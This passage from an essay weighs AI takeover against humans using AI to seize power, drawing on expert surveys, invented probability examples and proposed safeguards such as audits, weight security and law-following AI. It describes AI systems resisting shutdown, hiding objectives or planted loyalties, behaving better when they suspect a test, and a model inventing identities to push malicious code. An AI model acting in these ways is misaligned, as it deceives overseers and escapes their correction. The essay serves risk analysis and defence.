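The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios, and 20% for "other". Some researchers described the scenarios they had in mind under "other", most of which had no public write-up at the time.

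These shares are conditional on a catastrophe having happened, so they don't measure how likely one is. A researcher who thought there was a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe and gave misuse a 15% share would put the chance of a catastrophe from misuse at 3%. A colleague who gave misuse the same share but thought the overall chance was 2% would put the chance of a catastrophe from misuse at 0.3%.

Medians of separate questions can't simply be added, so means are better for grouping the scenarios. The mean for each of the five was between 15% and 18%, and the mean for "other" was 25%. The two scenarios that clearly involve autonomous AI therefore total 30% to 36%, as do war and misuse. Whichever category includes Part 1 of *What failure looks like*, autonomous AI or human-AI systems, has the higher total, at 45% to 54% against 30% to 36%.

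Christiano's story could reasonably go in either category. Its AI systems meet the targets that people gave them and nobody commands the whole, which makes it an uncommanded human-AI system. But people also lose influence to systems whose goals differ from theirs, and Clarke, Carlier and Schuett grouped the story with the two takeover scenarios as a concern about powerful, misaligned AI. The median researcher gave those three scenarios 50% in total. Classifying the story might still not settle which category is more likely, because the 25% for "other" is large enough to reverse the order if most of those scenarios belong to the category that is behind.

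Clarke, Carlier and Schuett told researchers to leave a case out of part 1 if either of the takeover scenarios also occurred. If a society gradually lost its influence and an AI then took over, the case would count as an AI takeover. This rule assigns such cases to autonomous AI, whereas a survey that classified catastrophes by how they began would assign them to human-AI systems.

The researchers disagreed widely. Nearly nine in ten gave 10% or less to at least two scenarios, yet every scenario received 70% or more from at least one researcher. For "superintelligence", a quarter of the answers were 5% or lower and a quarter were 20% or higher. Estimates differed from the mean by an average of 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the scenario. If the researchers had split into six equal groups, each completely certain of a different option, that average would have been about 28 points.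 The actual disagreement was smaller, but similar averages still don't show that these specialists agreed the scenarios were equally likely.

Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Of those surveyed, 69% said they had lowered their estimate for "superintelligence" since entering the field. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett suggested that researchers might have come to think other scenarios would happen first.

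The definition of an AI catastrophe was also a problem, because it included any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. One reader pointed out that this would technically cover a nuclear war in 2050 if a well-aligned AI would have prevented it but nobody had built one by then. The surveyors replied that they had meant to include such cases, but agreed that it was unclear whether respondents had understood this. Respondents who did might have given war a larger share.

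### What two expert panels found in 2026

Newer panels are larger but measured something different. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons, and can then change their answers, over three rounds between September and November 2025.

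The experts estimated the chance that each risk would have catastrophic results by 2030. They did this first for a world in which governments and companies carry on as they are, and then for one in which they take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. Five of the 24 risks bear most closely on the comparison:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new precautions | With pragmatic precautions | Category |
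|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | Either |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | Mostly commanded human-AI systems |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | Human-AI systems |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% | Mostly autonomous AI |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | Uncommanded human-AI systems |

The 17% figure for misalignment includes the 8 percentage points that the experts thought precautions would remove. On these numbers, people who gather power look about as dangerous as misaligned AI, and people with weapons look slightly more dangerous. But the differences are smaller than the uncertainty. For weapons and cyberattacks, Saeri and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval from 15.1% to 27.5%.

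Adding up the human-AI rows and comparing the total with misalignment would be a mistake because the risks overlap. For example, an AI that helped to make a biological weapon could fall under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Dangerous capabilities, which has the highest figure in the table, covers harm from malicious people, misaligned AI and malfunction. Each expert also rated only the risks they knew about, so the figures come from different groups of between 34 and 163 people.

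A more basic difficulty is that few of these catastrophes would be existential. The threshold was a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm that Saeri and colleagues judged comparable, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. A wave of cyberattacks could easily cost $100 billion without threatening humanity's future. Saeri and colleagues also put a permanent authoritarian regime at this level, although they acknowledge that it might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. The ranking could be quite different for existential catastrophes, because weapons might cause many disasters just above the threshold while misalignment causes fewer but worse ones.

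The panel's probabilities are also high compared with those of forecasters. Saeri and colleagues mention forecasting tournaments with a stricter threshold, such as 800 million deaths, whose participants gave between a 0.01% and 0.35% chance of reaching it by 2030. The stricter threshold accounts for part of the gap. Saeri and colleagues also note that experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do, and that people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be unusually worried.

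In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked another panel of forecasters and experts about the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 10% if AI can match or surpass the best people at intellectual and physical work by 2030, and at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant by then. The institute did not ask the panel to divide these figures between autonomous AI and people who use AI.

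The answers to its question about smaller disasters offer a hint. The median expert put the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 62%. In their written reasons, panel members most often cited errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, or cyberattacks. Military systems came next, and deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower, alongside transport accidents. But this ranking covers smaller disasters, and an infrastructure failure that kills 50 people has little to do with humans losing control.

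The panel's median expert also gave a chance of about 25% that, if AI progresses rapidly, two of eight large democracies, including the United States and Germany, would become authoritarian by 2040. That is much higher than the 10% forecast, but the event is much milder, since countries have recovered from authoritarian rule many times. The 10% forecast, however, uses a threshold based on deaths, so it would not count a dictator who permanently took over the world without killing many people.

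Neither panel compared autonomous AI with human-AI systems as causes of existential catastrophe. The 2020 survey did, but AI has progressed rapidly in the about six years since then.

### Davidson's two estimates of 10%

In August 2025 Davidson told AXRP that he put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a number he called "very made up". He put the chance of an AI takeover at about the same.

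Davidson thinks several of the steps towards a coup are fairly likely. Probably only a few companies will develop superintelligent AI. The government could take a lot of control over it if it tried. Otherwise, power would stay with a handful of executives whom nobody effectively checks. Davidson expects many of these executives to use AI to gain a little more influence, and says Elon Musk has already done so by changing the instructions of his company's chatbot, Grok, so that it promotes political views he likes.

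Other steps are less likely. An executive would have to do something outrageous, such as ordering a secret loyalty, and might not be willing to. By then governments might have introduced checks that made it difficult. The plan would also have to work technically. Davidson suggested treating these as two steps with a 40% chance each, which gives 16%. If the steps he considers fairly likely had a combined chance of about 60%, the result would be close to his 10% estimate. He began to wonder whether that estimate was too low, because a president and a company each have their own route. If each route had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one coup would be 19%.

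The two estimates of 10% do not describe comparable events. The first covers only coups in the United States, while an AI takeover could begin anywhere. Also, not every coup would lead to lasting domination of the world. If half of American coups did, the figure to compare with the AI takeover estimate would be 5%. Davidson did not give a date for either estimate, so they may cover different periods.

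On the other hand, coups in the United States are a small part of what human-AI systems could do. Davidson considers the risk very large in China and Russia, whose leaders start with far more power, and he sometimes feels hopeless about how to prevent it. He says someone who cares only about the very long term might worry less about coups in weaker countries, whose rulers would probably have little influence over humanity's future. His figure also leaves out wars, terrorism and the uncommanded failures that Christiano and Critch describe. A reasonable total estimate for human-AI systems could be well above or well below 10%, depending on how many of these disasters would be permanent.

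Davidson ranks AI-enabled coups second in importance to AI takeover, but he thinks an additional person should work on coups because so few people do.

### An example of competing risks

Timing can matter as much as the size of each risk. AI might help people seize power or fight a war years before any AI could take over by itself. If one of those catastrophes came first and was permanent, an AI takeover might never happen. Statisticians call dangers that can pre-empt one another competing risks. For example, a patient who dies of a heart attack at 60 cannot die of cancer at 70, so better treatment for heart disease will slightly raise the number of deaths from cancer.

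The following numbers are invented. Suppose human-AI systems carry a 1% risk of existential catastrophe every year. For the first T years, AI cannot take over by itself. After that, autonomous AI adds a risk of 2% a year for ten years, and then people learn to control both dangers. Only the first catastrophe counts.

If T is five, the world has about a 95.1% chance (0.99⁵) of getting through the first phase. Human-AI systems cause a catastrophe in the other 4.9% of cases. In the second phase, the total risk is 3% a year, or about 26.3% over ten years for a world that gets that far. Human-AI systems account for a third of this risk and autonomous AI for two-thirds. Multiplying these shares by the 95.1% chance of reaching the second phase gives about 8.3% and 16.6%. Over both phases, the total is therefore about 13% for human-AI systems and 17% for autonomous AI.

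| Assumption | Human-AI systems | Autonomous AI | No catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase lasts 5 years | 13% | 17% | 70% |
| First phase lasts 10 years | 17% | 16% | 67% |
| First phase lasts 5 years, and half the human-AI cases later become AI rule | 7% | 23% | 70% |

If the first phase lasts ten years, human-AI systems become the more likely source of catastrophe, although neither yearly risk has changed. The ranking changes when the first phase lasts a little over eight years. Two people could therefore agree on both yearly risks and still disagree about which source is more likely to cause a catastrophe, because one expects capable autonomous AI five years later than the other.

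The last row of the table shows the effect of takeover from within. If half the rulers who seize power with AI eventually become its figureheads, and each catastrophe is classified by its final form, autonomous AI's share is more than three times that of human-AI systems. The chance that the world avoids catastrophe is still 70%. Someone who expects most rulers to lose control, as O'Connell and colleagues do, can accept that people will start many of the catastrophes and still consider autonomous AI the main danger.

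If a treaty in this example made human-AI catastrophes impossible from the start, the risk of a catastrophe caused by autonomous AI would rise from 17% to about 18%, because some worlds that a dictator would have ruined would survive long enough to face a rogue AI. The treaty would still clearly be worthwhile, since total risk would fall from 30% to about 18%, but that reduction is slightly smaller than the 13 percentage points in the table.

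### How one takeover changes the odds of the other

The example so far assumes that a coup either rules out a later takeover by autonomous AI or doesn't change the risk of one. A real coup could make a later AI takeover less likely, by ending a race between companies, or more likely, by giving an AI control of an army.

Davidson's side had argued that even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, work to prevent coups would be valuable because so few people do it. In the online discussion of Forethought's report on coups, a commenter replied that if a human takeover were that much less bad, it "might be the best thing that could happen to humanity", since it would end the competition that causes most of the risk of AI takeover.

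The reply depends on which futures a coup would replace. Imagine 100 possible futures without coups, of which 20 end in AI takeover and 80 go well. If an AI takeover destroys all of a future's value, the average loss is 20%. Now suppose coups happen in ten of these futures, and each coup prevents AI takeover but destroys a tenth of that future's value. If the coups are spread evenly across all the futures, they replace two AI takeovers and eight good outcomes. The remaining 18 takeovers and the ten coups produce an average loss of 19%, slightly less than without coups. If all ten coups happen in futures that would have gone well, they prevent no takeovers and raise the average loss to 21%.

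Finnveden, who co-wrote the report, thought the second picture was closer to the truth. Anyone who attempts an AI-enabled coup has to trust the AI with enormous power and can hardly ask other people to monitor it, because most people oppose the coup. A misaligned AI would then have an excellent opportunity to keep that power. If the AI hands the power back, alignment has probably gone well, and an AI takeover was unlikely in that future anyway. He agreed that the risk of AI takeover would be much lower after a successful coup, partly because the coup would end the race within that country and partly because its success would be evidence that alignment had gone well.

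Another participant doubted that the remaining risk would be much lower, because a coup in one country would end the race there but might leave a reckless race between countries. Finnveden answered that a country with a large lead and AI good enough for a coup might soon be able to end the international race too, but conceded that this would not work if its rivals were close behind.

The participant also questioned how much a successful coup would reveal about the AI. If a misaligned AI found it useful to take over a country through a human leader, it might hand power back to him as a tactic and go on using him while it gathered more. If people were careless enough to allow a coup, which almost nobody wants, they were probably careless about alignment too. Many of the precautions they neglected, such as good computer security and inspections of AI systems, would have reduced both dangers.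 Finnveden called this a good point.

The argument about carelessness suggests that the two risks tend to rise and fall together, so coups would be more likely in futures where AI takeover is also likely. Finnveden's argument about successful coups suggests the opposite. Both could be right, because carelessness affects how many coups people attempt and misalignment affects how many of those attempts leave a person in charge, but nobody has measured either effect.

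Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Finnveden asked how to classify a coup after which the leader believes he rules, but the AI is practically certain to replace him once he is no longer useful in international politics. His claim that a genuine human takeover makes a later AI takeover much less likely is stronger if such a coup counts as an AI takeover, and weaker if it counts as a human takeover, because many human takeovers would then lead to AI rule. He noted that the classification doesn't change what happens.

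Success at alignment could also reduce one risk while increasing the other. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents this as a dilemma about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's. A misaligned AGI might disempower humanity, while an aligned one pursues human goals, giving enormous power to whoever controls it. The paper suggests that plausibly no human can be trusted with that much power.

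Alignment can reduce the total risk of catastrophe despite the dilemma. Suppose better alignment prevents ten AI takeovers in every 100 futures, and someone uses the aligned AI to seize lasting power in three of those ten. The other seven avoid both kinds of takeover. Alignment would make things worse overall only if people abused it in nearly every future where it prevented an AI takeover, or if a human takeover were considerably worse than an AI takeover.

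### Would a human takeover be worse?

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human takeover, though he labels the piece a rough research note and says he is less confident in it than usual.

He first considers the character of AI systems. The ones he had used were patient, honest and selfless, and he thinks this is because of their training. Evolution often rewarded people for being selfish or cruel when they could get away with it, and ordinary life still does. Developers reward an AI for appearing helpful and kind, and they can watch its behaviour much more closely than any society can watch its members. He accepts that developers may accidentally reward an AI for deceiving them once it is cleverer than they are.

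But the comparison should be between the AIs and the people who would attempt a takeover, and both are likely to have worse values than average. This can change which takeover looks worse. Suppose five people score 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 for the quality of their values, and five AIs score 10, 50, 70, 80 and 90. The AIs average 60 and the people average 50. If any person or AI scoring below 35 would seize power, however, the human ruler would score 30 and the AI ruler 10. Davidson thinks this selection effect makes AI takeover look worse, because we know roughly how much people's values vary and know much less about the values of future AIs.

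He gives two reasons why the effect might be modest. First, he thinks an AI's decision to take over depends less on whether its ultimate aims are good than on whether it accepts limits on how it may pursue them. An AI could care about human happiness and still refuse to let people switch it off because it believed they would be happier under its rule. A takeover would therefore show that developers had failed to make the AI accept correction, but would be weaker evidence that they had failed to give it decent aims. Second, he doubts that an AI would care about something wholly alien. He thinks people and AIs divide the world into similar concepts, and that developers will largely succeed in steering AIs towards aims people would recognise as good.

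Selection could be severe among people too. Davidson expects someone who seizes power for a small group to have "dark triad" traits, which are narcissism, manipulativeness and a lack of empathy. Even if such people are rare, they could be common among would-be dictators. For example, imagine a population in which 20 people in every 1,000 are sadists. If half of the sadists and 2% of everyone else would seize absolute power given the chance, then 10 sadists and about 20 others would seize it. Sadists would make up about a third of that group, although they are only 2% of the population.

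Davidson thinks people are more likely than AIs to torture out of sadism or take revenge. An indifferent AI would have no reason to do either, and developers will try not to encourage sadism or vengefulness in AI. He also thinks people are more likely to make enormous mistakes, for example by mishandling threats or dangerous new technologies. An AI capable of taking over the world would be clever enough to avoid many of these mistakes, but a human ruler could also avoid them by following an AI's advice.

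Davidson raises several objections to his own view. A ruler who already has the whole world and great wealth has less reason to mistreat anyone, since many people are cruel because it gets them something. Future AIs may also be less kind than the ones he knew. Developers are running out of internet text and increasingly train AIs on automatically scored tasks, such as writing software. This could produce an AI that loves steady progress and tidy code and cares about little else. If it took over, it might fill the future with activity of no value to anyone. He still expects it to retain some concern for people from the rest of its training.

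The objection about training has grown stronger since Davidson wrote the note in January 2025. In AISI's tests in July 2026, Mythos 5 invented identities to press a stranger into accepting malicious code. It had probably received plenty of training in kindness, yet it behaved badly in pursuit of a task, which is the kind of failure Davidson worried automated training would encourage. This is weak evidence about what a ruling AI would do with the world, but it suggests that an AI's behavior in conversation is a poor guide to how it behaves when it has a goal and can act.

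MIRI would reject Davidson's argument at an earlier step. It expects training to leave an AI with goals that have almost nothing to do with what people value. If that is right, the AI's good behaviour would be no evidence of its aims, and it would kill everyone as a side effect of its projects. A human ruler, however cruel, needs living people. How bad AI takeover would be therefore depends largely on whether AIs will have recognisably human aims, and anyone confident that they will not should think it much worse than human takeover.

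Which outcome is worse also depends on what a person values. Davidson asks how well a ruler would use the resources of the universe over the long run. By that standard, an AI that killed everyone but then created a great many happy minds could be better than a dictator who kept people alive and wasted everything else. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today and their children would strongly prefer the dictator, even if they accepted all of Davidson's claims about character.

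### How a tenfold difference in severity changes the priority

To decide which category is the greater danger, we have to multiply how likely each is by how bad it would be. The invented example with a five-year first phase gave human-AI systems about 13% and autonomous AI about 17%. A tenfold difference in severity, in either direction, overwhelms the gap between these numbers:

| Severity | Expected loss from human-AI systems | Expected loss from autonomous AI | Which matters more |
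|---|---|---|---|
| Both equally bad | 13 | 17 | Autonomous AI, slightly |
| AI catastrophe ten times as bad | 1.3 | 17 | Autonomous AI, by about 13 times |
| Human-AI catastrophe ten times as bad | 13 | 1.7 | Human-AI systems, by about 8 times |

The figures are probability points, weighted so that the worse catastrophe counts in full. If half the human-AI cases later become AI rule, the last row changes to about 7 for human-AI systems and 2.3 for autonomous AI, so human-AI systems still come first, but by a factor of three. In this example, someone sure of the severity would not need to know whether the first phase lasts five years or ten.

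Few people can be that sure. Davidson argues only that human takeover might be worse, not that it is ten times worse. The figure of a tenth for human takeover was a concession for the sake of argument in the coups discussion. A single figure for human-AI systems is also too crude, because the category includes a world dictatorship, a war that kills most people, and an economy that slowly stops serving anyone. Davidson's argument about cruel rulers doesn't apply to the last of these, because it has no ruler.

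Someone deciding where to spend money also has to consider how much difference it would make. Suppose each kind of takeover has a 10% chance, as in Davidson's estimates, and a human takeover is a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. Then AI takeover accounts for ten times as much expected harm. But if very few people work on coups, there may still be cheap ways to prevent them. An extra $10 million might reduce the chance of a coup from 10% to 9%, while the same money added to the larger field working on AI takeover might reduce that chance from 10% to 9.9%. Both would prevent the same expected harm, because the coup is a tenth as bad.

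With severities so far apart, small side effects matter. Finnveden pointed out in the discussion that if the work on preventing coups accidentally raised the chance of AI takeover from 10% to 10.1%, the increase would cancel the work's whole benefit. For anyone who thinks a human takeover would be as bad as an AI takeover, it would cancel only a tenth of the benefit. Finnveden also said that side effects would vary greatly between measures. A government that insisted on inspecting AI systems because it feared a coup could lower both risks.

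## What each category asks of developers and governments

A measure against one kind of AI catastrophe may do nothing to prevent another, and some measures make other kinds more likely. For example, a developer who makes an AI follow its owner's orders perfectly also helps a general planning to seize a state. Governments and companies therefore need to know which step towards disaster each measure would block.

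Existing measures cover the categories unevenly. For risks from AI systems, Chin lists building AI that is not an agent and making agents' activity more visible. For intentional misuse, developers can check who their customers are, disrupt malicious users and protect their models better. For risks from people and AI in combination, the only measure listed is "frameworks for human-AI collaboration". Chin also lists a few measures for structural risks, such as safety engineers' method for studying how a system can fail even when each of its parts works.

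### Building AI that does not seek power

Alignment researchers aim to make Carlsmith's third premise false. If developers knew how to train a capable AI that did not seek power in unintended ways, it could run a company's computers for years with no reason to escape. Researchers also try to read a model's aims from its internal workings, so that developers need not rely on its behaviour alone. This work fails if a dangerous AI passes every test researchers can devise, or if a careless company ignores their methods. Even complete success would not stop a general from misusing an AI that shares his aims.

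Another approach is to build AI that has no goals. In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, and several colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and report how uncertain each answer was. People could use it for research or as a guardrail on AI agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that chance was too high.

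The guardrail would have to consider an agent's actions together as well as one by one. Suppose it blocks any action with more than a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster. An agent that took 10,000 independent actions just below that limit would have about a 63% chance of causing at least one disaster. The proposal would also have to work despite the competition Gwern describes, in which customers prefer an AI that does the work to one that gives advice. An AI without goals can still help people with harmful goals. If the general asked a Scientist AI which of his officers were most likely to oppose him, it might identify them accurately.

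### Limiting what people can do with AI

A company that sells access to its AI can ask customers who they are, watch for suspicious requests and close accounts, as Anthropic did with the GTG-1002 hackers. These checks are suited to stopping a few outsiders, such as a cult that wants to make a virus. They are nearly useless against a president or the company's own chief executive, because either would pass an identity check and the chief executive could tell the staff to stop checking.

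Forethought therefore proposes rules that would also bind powerful users. Developers would write some of these rules into the model spec, a document describing how an AI should behave, which they train it to follow. Others would go into contracts between AI companies and governments. The rules would require AI systems to obey the law, refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty, and never use a government's powers for a party's benefit.

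The military rules are meant to restore the need for many people's cooperation. One option is to keep the existing chain of command and give each junior officer a small group of robots, so that a general could command a large force only through human subordinates. Another is to let large groups of robots act together, but only on orders that several people have approved, with more approvals required for bigger changes of plan. A court might have a veto. Forethought also suggests an off-switch that works by simple, fixed rules and does not depend on the robot's AI. More tentatively, it suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens.

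A leader on the way to seizing power could repeal many of these rules. Forethought accepts this, but argues that a leader who never has a clear opportunity may never consider a coup. It adds that rules are harder to remove if they impose little burden and people understand the reasons for them. It also argues that powerful people should want these rules now, because none of them can be sure who would end up in control. That argument will persuade fewer leaders once one of them is far ahead.

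Sharing access to AI would keep any one group from having much better advice and tools than its opponents. How widely to share depends on the capability. Forethought would usually give the public access to AI that is skilled at strategy and politics, so that an opposition party could plan as well as a president. People who protect critical computer systems would get hacking capabilities first, so they could fix weaknesses before anyone else exploited them. Weapons design would stay restricted, but several branches of government would supervise it. Access to the model may not be enough, however, if a president can run a million copies and the opposition can afford only a hundred.

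### Preserving people's influence

Even if every company obeyed those rules, they would not stop an economy from drifting away from human needs. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have, limiting the decisions and property that AI systems may control, taxing the revenue that AI produces, and making democratic institutions faster and more representative. These measures are meant to take effect while companies and governments still need people's work and consent.

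A tax can correct the incentive in the hypothetical town of twenty companies, where each gains $9 million by automating, at the others' expense. If the town charged $10 million for automating, a company would lose $1 million by doing so and would keep its staff instead. But companies in a neighbouring town wouldn't pay the tax and could undercut those that did keep their staff. The companies would also lobby against the tax, and Kulveit and colleagues expect such lobbying to weaken laws of this kind.

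A government strong enough to control automated companies would also be a more attractive target for anyone planning a coup. Using the state to protect people's economic influence therefore makes sense only if people also keep their influence over the state.

### Measures that address several dangers at once

An alignment audit investigates whether a model has hidden objectives. It could find one that an executive planted or one that training produced by accident. Forethought wants independent auditors to see the model's internal workings, its training data, its training code and the record of changes to that code. A 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues suggests that such access matters. They trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model and its training data succeeded, and the team that could only talk to the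 model failed.

A planted loyalty can be harder to find than an accidental aim because its author may be helping to run the audit and can test in advance whether the loyalty shows. But somebody had to give instructions, write code or prepare data to plant it, and any of these may leave evidence of intent that an accidental aim would not. Auditors should therefore examine both the model and the people who made it. Neither kind of audit helps much if a president openly demands robots that obey him, because the loyalty is not hidden.

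Models that recognise tests make audits less reliable. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that about 13% of the time this model, which Anthropic released in 2025, openly showed that it suspected a test, and that it then generally behaved unusually well. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with that suspicion, misaligned behaviour increased in some cases, although the model still behaved at least as well as its predecessors. The researchers found no secret plan, but they did find that the model behaved well partly because it suspected a test.

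Securing model weights against unauthorized copying also serves more than one purpose, because it makes it harder for a foreign government to steal the model and for the model to copy itself elsewhere. To prevent a coup as well, security has to constrain the company's most senior people, who normally decide who gets access. Forethought recommends giving different teams control of different stages of development and having several people review all the code. A company could also store a digital fingerprint of the finished model in several places. Checking the model against that fingerprint would reveal later tampering, but not a loyalty that someone inserted before the company took the fingerprint.

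This is difficult because researchers frequently retrain models to test ideas, and any such retraining could produce a version without safeguards. Forethought suggests logging risky work and comparing it with each person's duties, or requiring several people to approve it. It would apply stricter checks to projects that use a lot of computing power, because these are more likely to give a model a loyalty that nobody else can detect.

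Records of how computing power is used could reveal both an executive's secret project and a group of AI agents doing work nobody assigned. But the records must be nearly complete. If a company has 100,000 chips and can account for 97% of their use, 3,000 chips' worth of work remains unexplained. A small change to an existing model might need fewer chips than that, so monitoring detects large projects better than small changes.

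Whistleblowers can report what isn't in the records, and Forethought recommends secure channels and protection from retaliation. This safeguard weakens as AI replaces the employees who might have noticed wrongdoing, so Forethought also proposes having AI systems alert independent outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup. None of the agents in the Hugging Face attack seems to have tried to alert a human, so developers can't assume that AI systems will do this without training. False alarms would also be a problem. If a model handled ten million conversations a day and wrongly reported one in 100,000, investigators would receive 100 false reports a day.

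These measures are least effective against uncommanded systems. Auditors can find hidden aims and employees can report crimes, but an economy could stop serving people without any hidden aim or crime.

### One project or several?

Some people want a government to bring the most advanced AI work into one national project. Companies would have no domestic rivals to race against, and the project could spend more time and money on safety. It could also better protect its model weights from foreign spies and from AI systems that tried to copy themselves. These are strong reasons to support such a project for someone worried mainly about autonomous AI.

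Forethought replies that one project would also make a coup easier. Nobody outside the project would understand its AI well enough to check for secret loyalties, and the AI systems helping with internal checks might themselves be disloyal. There would be no rival companies whose systems could monitor one another. The army and the government would depend on a single supplier, so one hidden loyalty or security flaw could affect everything they used. With no competitors, the project would also have less reason to share its best models.

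Whether to replace several racing companies with a single, more careful project depends partly on how bad a human takeover would be. Suppose five companies each have an independent 3% chance of causing an AI takeover, so the chance that at least one does is about 14%. The single project lowers that chance to 5% but raises the chance of a permanent human takeover from 2% to 11%. Both changes are about nine percentage points, so someone who considers the two outcomes equally bad would see no net benefit in the project, while someone who considers human takeover a tenth as bad would strongly support it.

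Forethought recommends avoiding centralisation unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. If a government does create a single project, Forethought would limit any individual's power within it, let several organisations sell access to its models, and give courts, legislators and preferably allied countries some oversight. It cites the Quebec Agreement of 1943, under which Britain and the United States needed each other's consent to use an atomic bomb, as a precedent for sharing decisions internationally. These conditions would reduce the danger but also bring back some of the delay and disagreement that centralisation was supposed to remove.

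### Should an AI obey or refuse?

The best argument for making an AI completely obedient is that its owner could always correct it or switch it off, so it could not take over by resisting. But it would also do the work that soldiers and officials might have refused to do for someone seizing power. An AI that could refuse orders would have to judge for itself which ones were wrong, and a misaligned AI might judge very badly.

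One compromise is "law-following AI", which the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2025. They want AI agents, especially those working for a government, to obey the law even when ordered to break it. This would stop the general's AI from arresting his opponents without a warrant. It would not stop a leader who had changed the law first, and some dangerous acts, such as giving an AI a secret loyalty, may not be illegal.

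Somebody also has to decide what an unclear law means. Forethought considers three answers, and finds a danger in each:

- The AI could follow the author's intentions, but an author might have intentions that nobody else could detect in the text.
- It could predict what a court or committee would decide. If every powerful AI deferred completely to a committee, the committee could stage a coup.
- It could make its own reasonable interpretation, but it might accept a loophole that nobody had foreseen.

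Forethought most firmly recommends searching for difficult cases in advance, including absurd ones, and testing both the rules and the AI on them. This would catch many mistakes, but it could not settle which of two rival presidents an AI should treat as legitimate if judges disagreed.

Anthropic tries to separate refusal from resistance in the constitution it published for Claude in 2026. It tells Claude to refuse to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate power, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Anthropic wants this refusal to act as a check, as it does when soldiers refuse to join a coup. It also tells Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight. Claude may object and decline to take part, but it should not deceive its overseers, sabotage their work or try to escape retraining.

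Letting an AI refuse orders seems better than requiring complete obedience, because an AI that merely declines to act poses little danger of taking over. But an executive who controlled the training process could retrain the AI to stop refusing, and it would not resist. The refusal is only as secure as the training process, which is why protection against senior insiders matters so much.

The second weakness concerns armies. Davidson argued in the AXRP interview that loyal robots making up a tenth of a force could be enough for a coup if the rest did nothing. If ten companies each supplied a tenth of an army's robots, one disloyal company would have that many. The coup would not be stopped if the other robots merely refused to take part. Robots that fought the plotters might stop it, but they would have to decide for themselves which government was lawful and use force on that judgement.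 Few people worried about AI takeover would want to build such robots. Keeping enough human soldiers to put down a revolt avoids part of this dilemma, but gives up some of the savings that made robots attractive.

### Should companies publish their models' weights?

If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run, study and change the model. No president or executive then has exclusive access to it. Outside researchers can look for hidden aims without asking permission, and a country that distrusts foreign suppliers can run its own copy. People who fear concentrated power have good reason to want weights published.

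A company that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor the model's use or recall every copy, even if the model turns out to be dangerously misaligned. Users can also remove the safeguards, as Esvelt's inexpensive retraining experiment showed. Esvelt concluded that publishing the weights of more capable models would let more people obtain pandemic agents, however well the developers had protected those models.

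Publishing a model also equalises power less than it seems to, because a citizen might run one copy on a home computer while the company ran a million in its data centres, and the company could keep its best model private. Publishing therefore makes most sense for models that add little to what attackers can already do. For more dangerous capabilities, giving access to several independent groups and recording how they use it would protect against a coup without giving every cult the same help. But a single general-purpose model may be good at both political strategy and biology, so a company cannot always publish one skill and withhold the other.

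### Does alignment research make things worse?

Nielsen thinks that much alignment research increases the risk it is supposed to reduce. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Christiano began developing this method in the mid-2010s. Earlier chatbots were often offensive, but the method made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass market, and ChatGPT's success helped start a very expensive race towards superintelligence. Nielsen expects this to happen repeatedly, as alignment makes each generation of AI acceptable to customers and governments and so funds a more powerful one. He also expects armies or criminals to adapt the same techniques for their own purposes.

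Nielsen compares alignment to a swimmer's arm strength. A swimmer with weak arms should strengthen them, but one who trained only for bigger arms would eventually swim worse. He accepts that control of AI may be helpful, but thinks researchers have mistaken it for the whole of safety. He believes that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he says he desperately hopes he is wrong.

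One reply is that good institutions could not govern an AI that defied them. People may need to avoid building superintelligence if they cannot control it, and they have to agree on how to use it if they can. Alignment research helps them find out whether they can control it. An autonomous AI also might not need a cheap recipe for ruin if people had already given it control of robots and infrastructure. Nielsen's focus on dangerous technologies captures this danger less well.

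Another reply is that an aligned AI could refuse to develop technologies that society was not ready for. People have sometimes foreseen such dangers early, and an AI might be better at this. Leo Szilard, for example, conceived of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before the discovery of fission. Nielsen answers that other groups would build AIs without this restraint unless one organisation became powerful enough to stop them all, and he regards such dominance as totalitarian.

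Alignment research also includes very different kinds of work. Research that makes a chatbot more pleasant helps a company sell it. An outside audit that finds a hidden objective gives the company a reason to delay the model and a government a reason to intervene. Nielsen's criticism is convincing about research that makes chatbots more pleasant but much weaker about outside audits. Independent audits could pass his own test, which is whether work makes AI companies more central and powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society.

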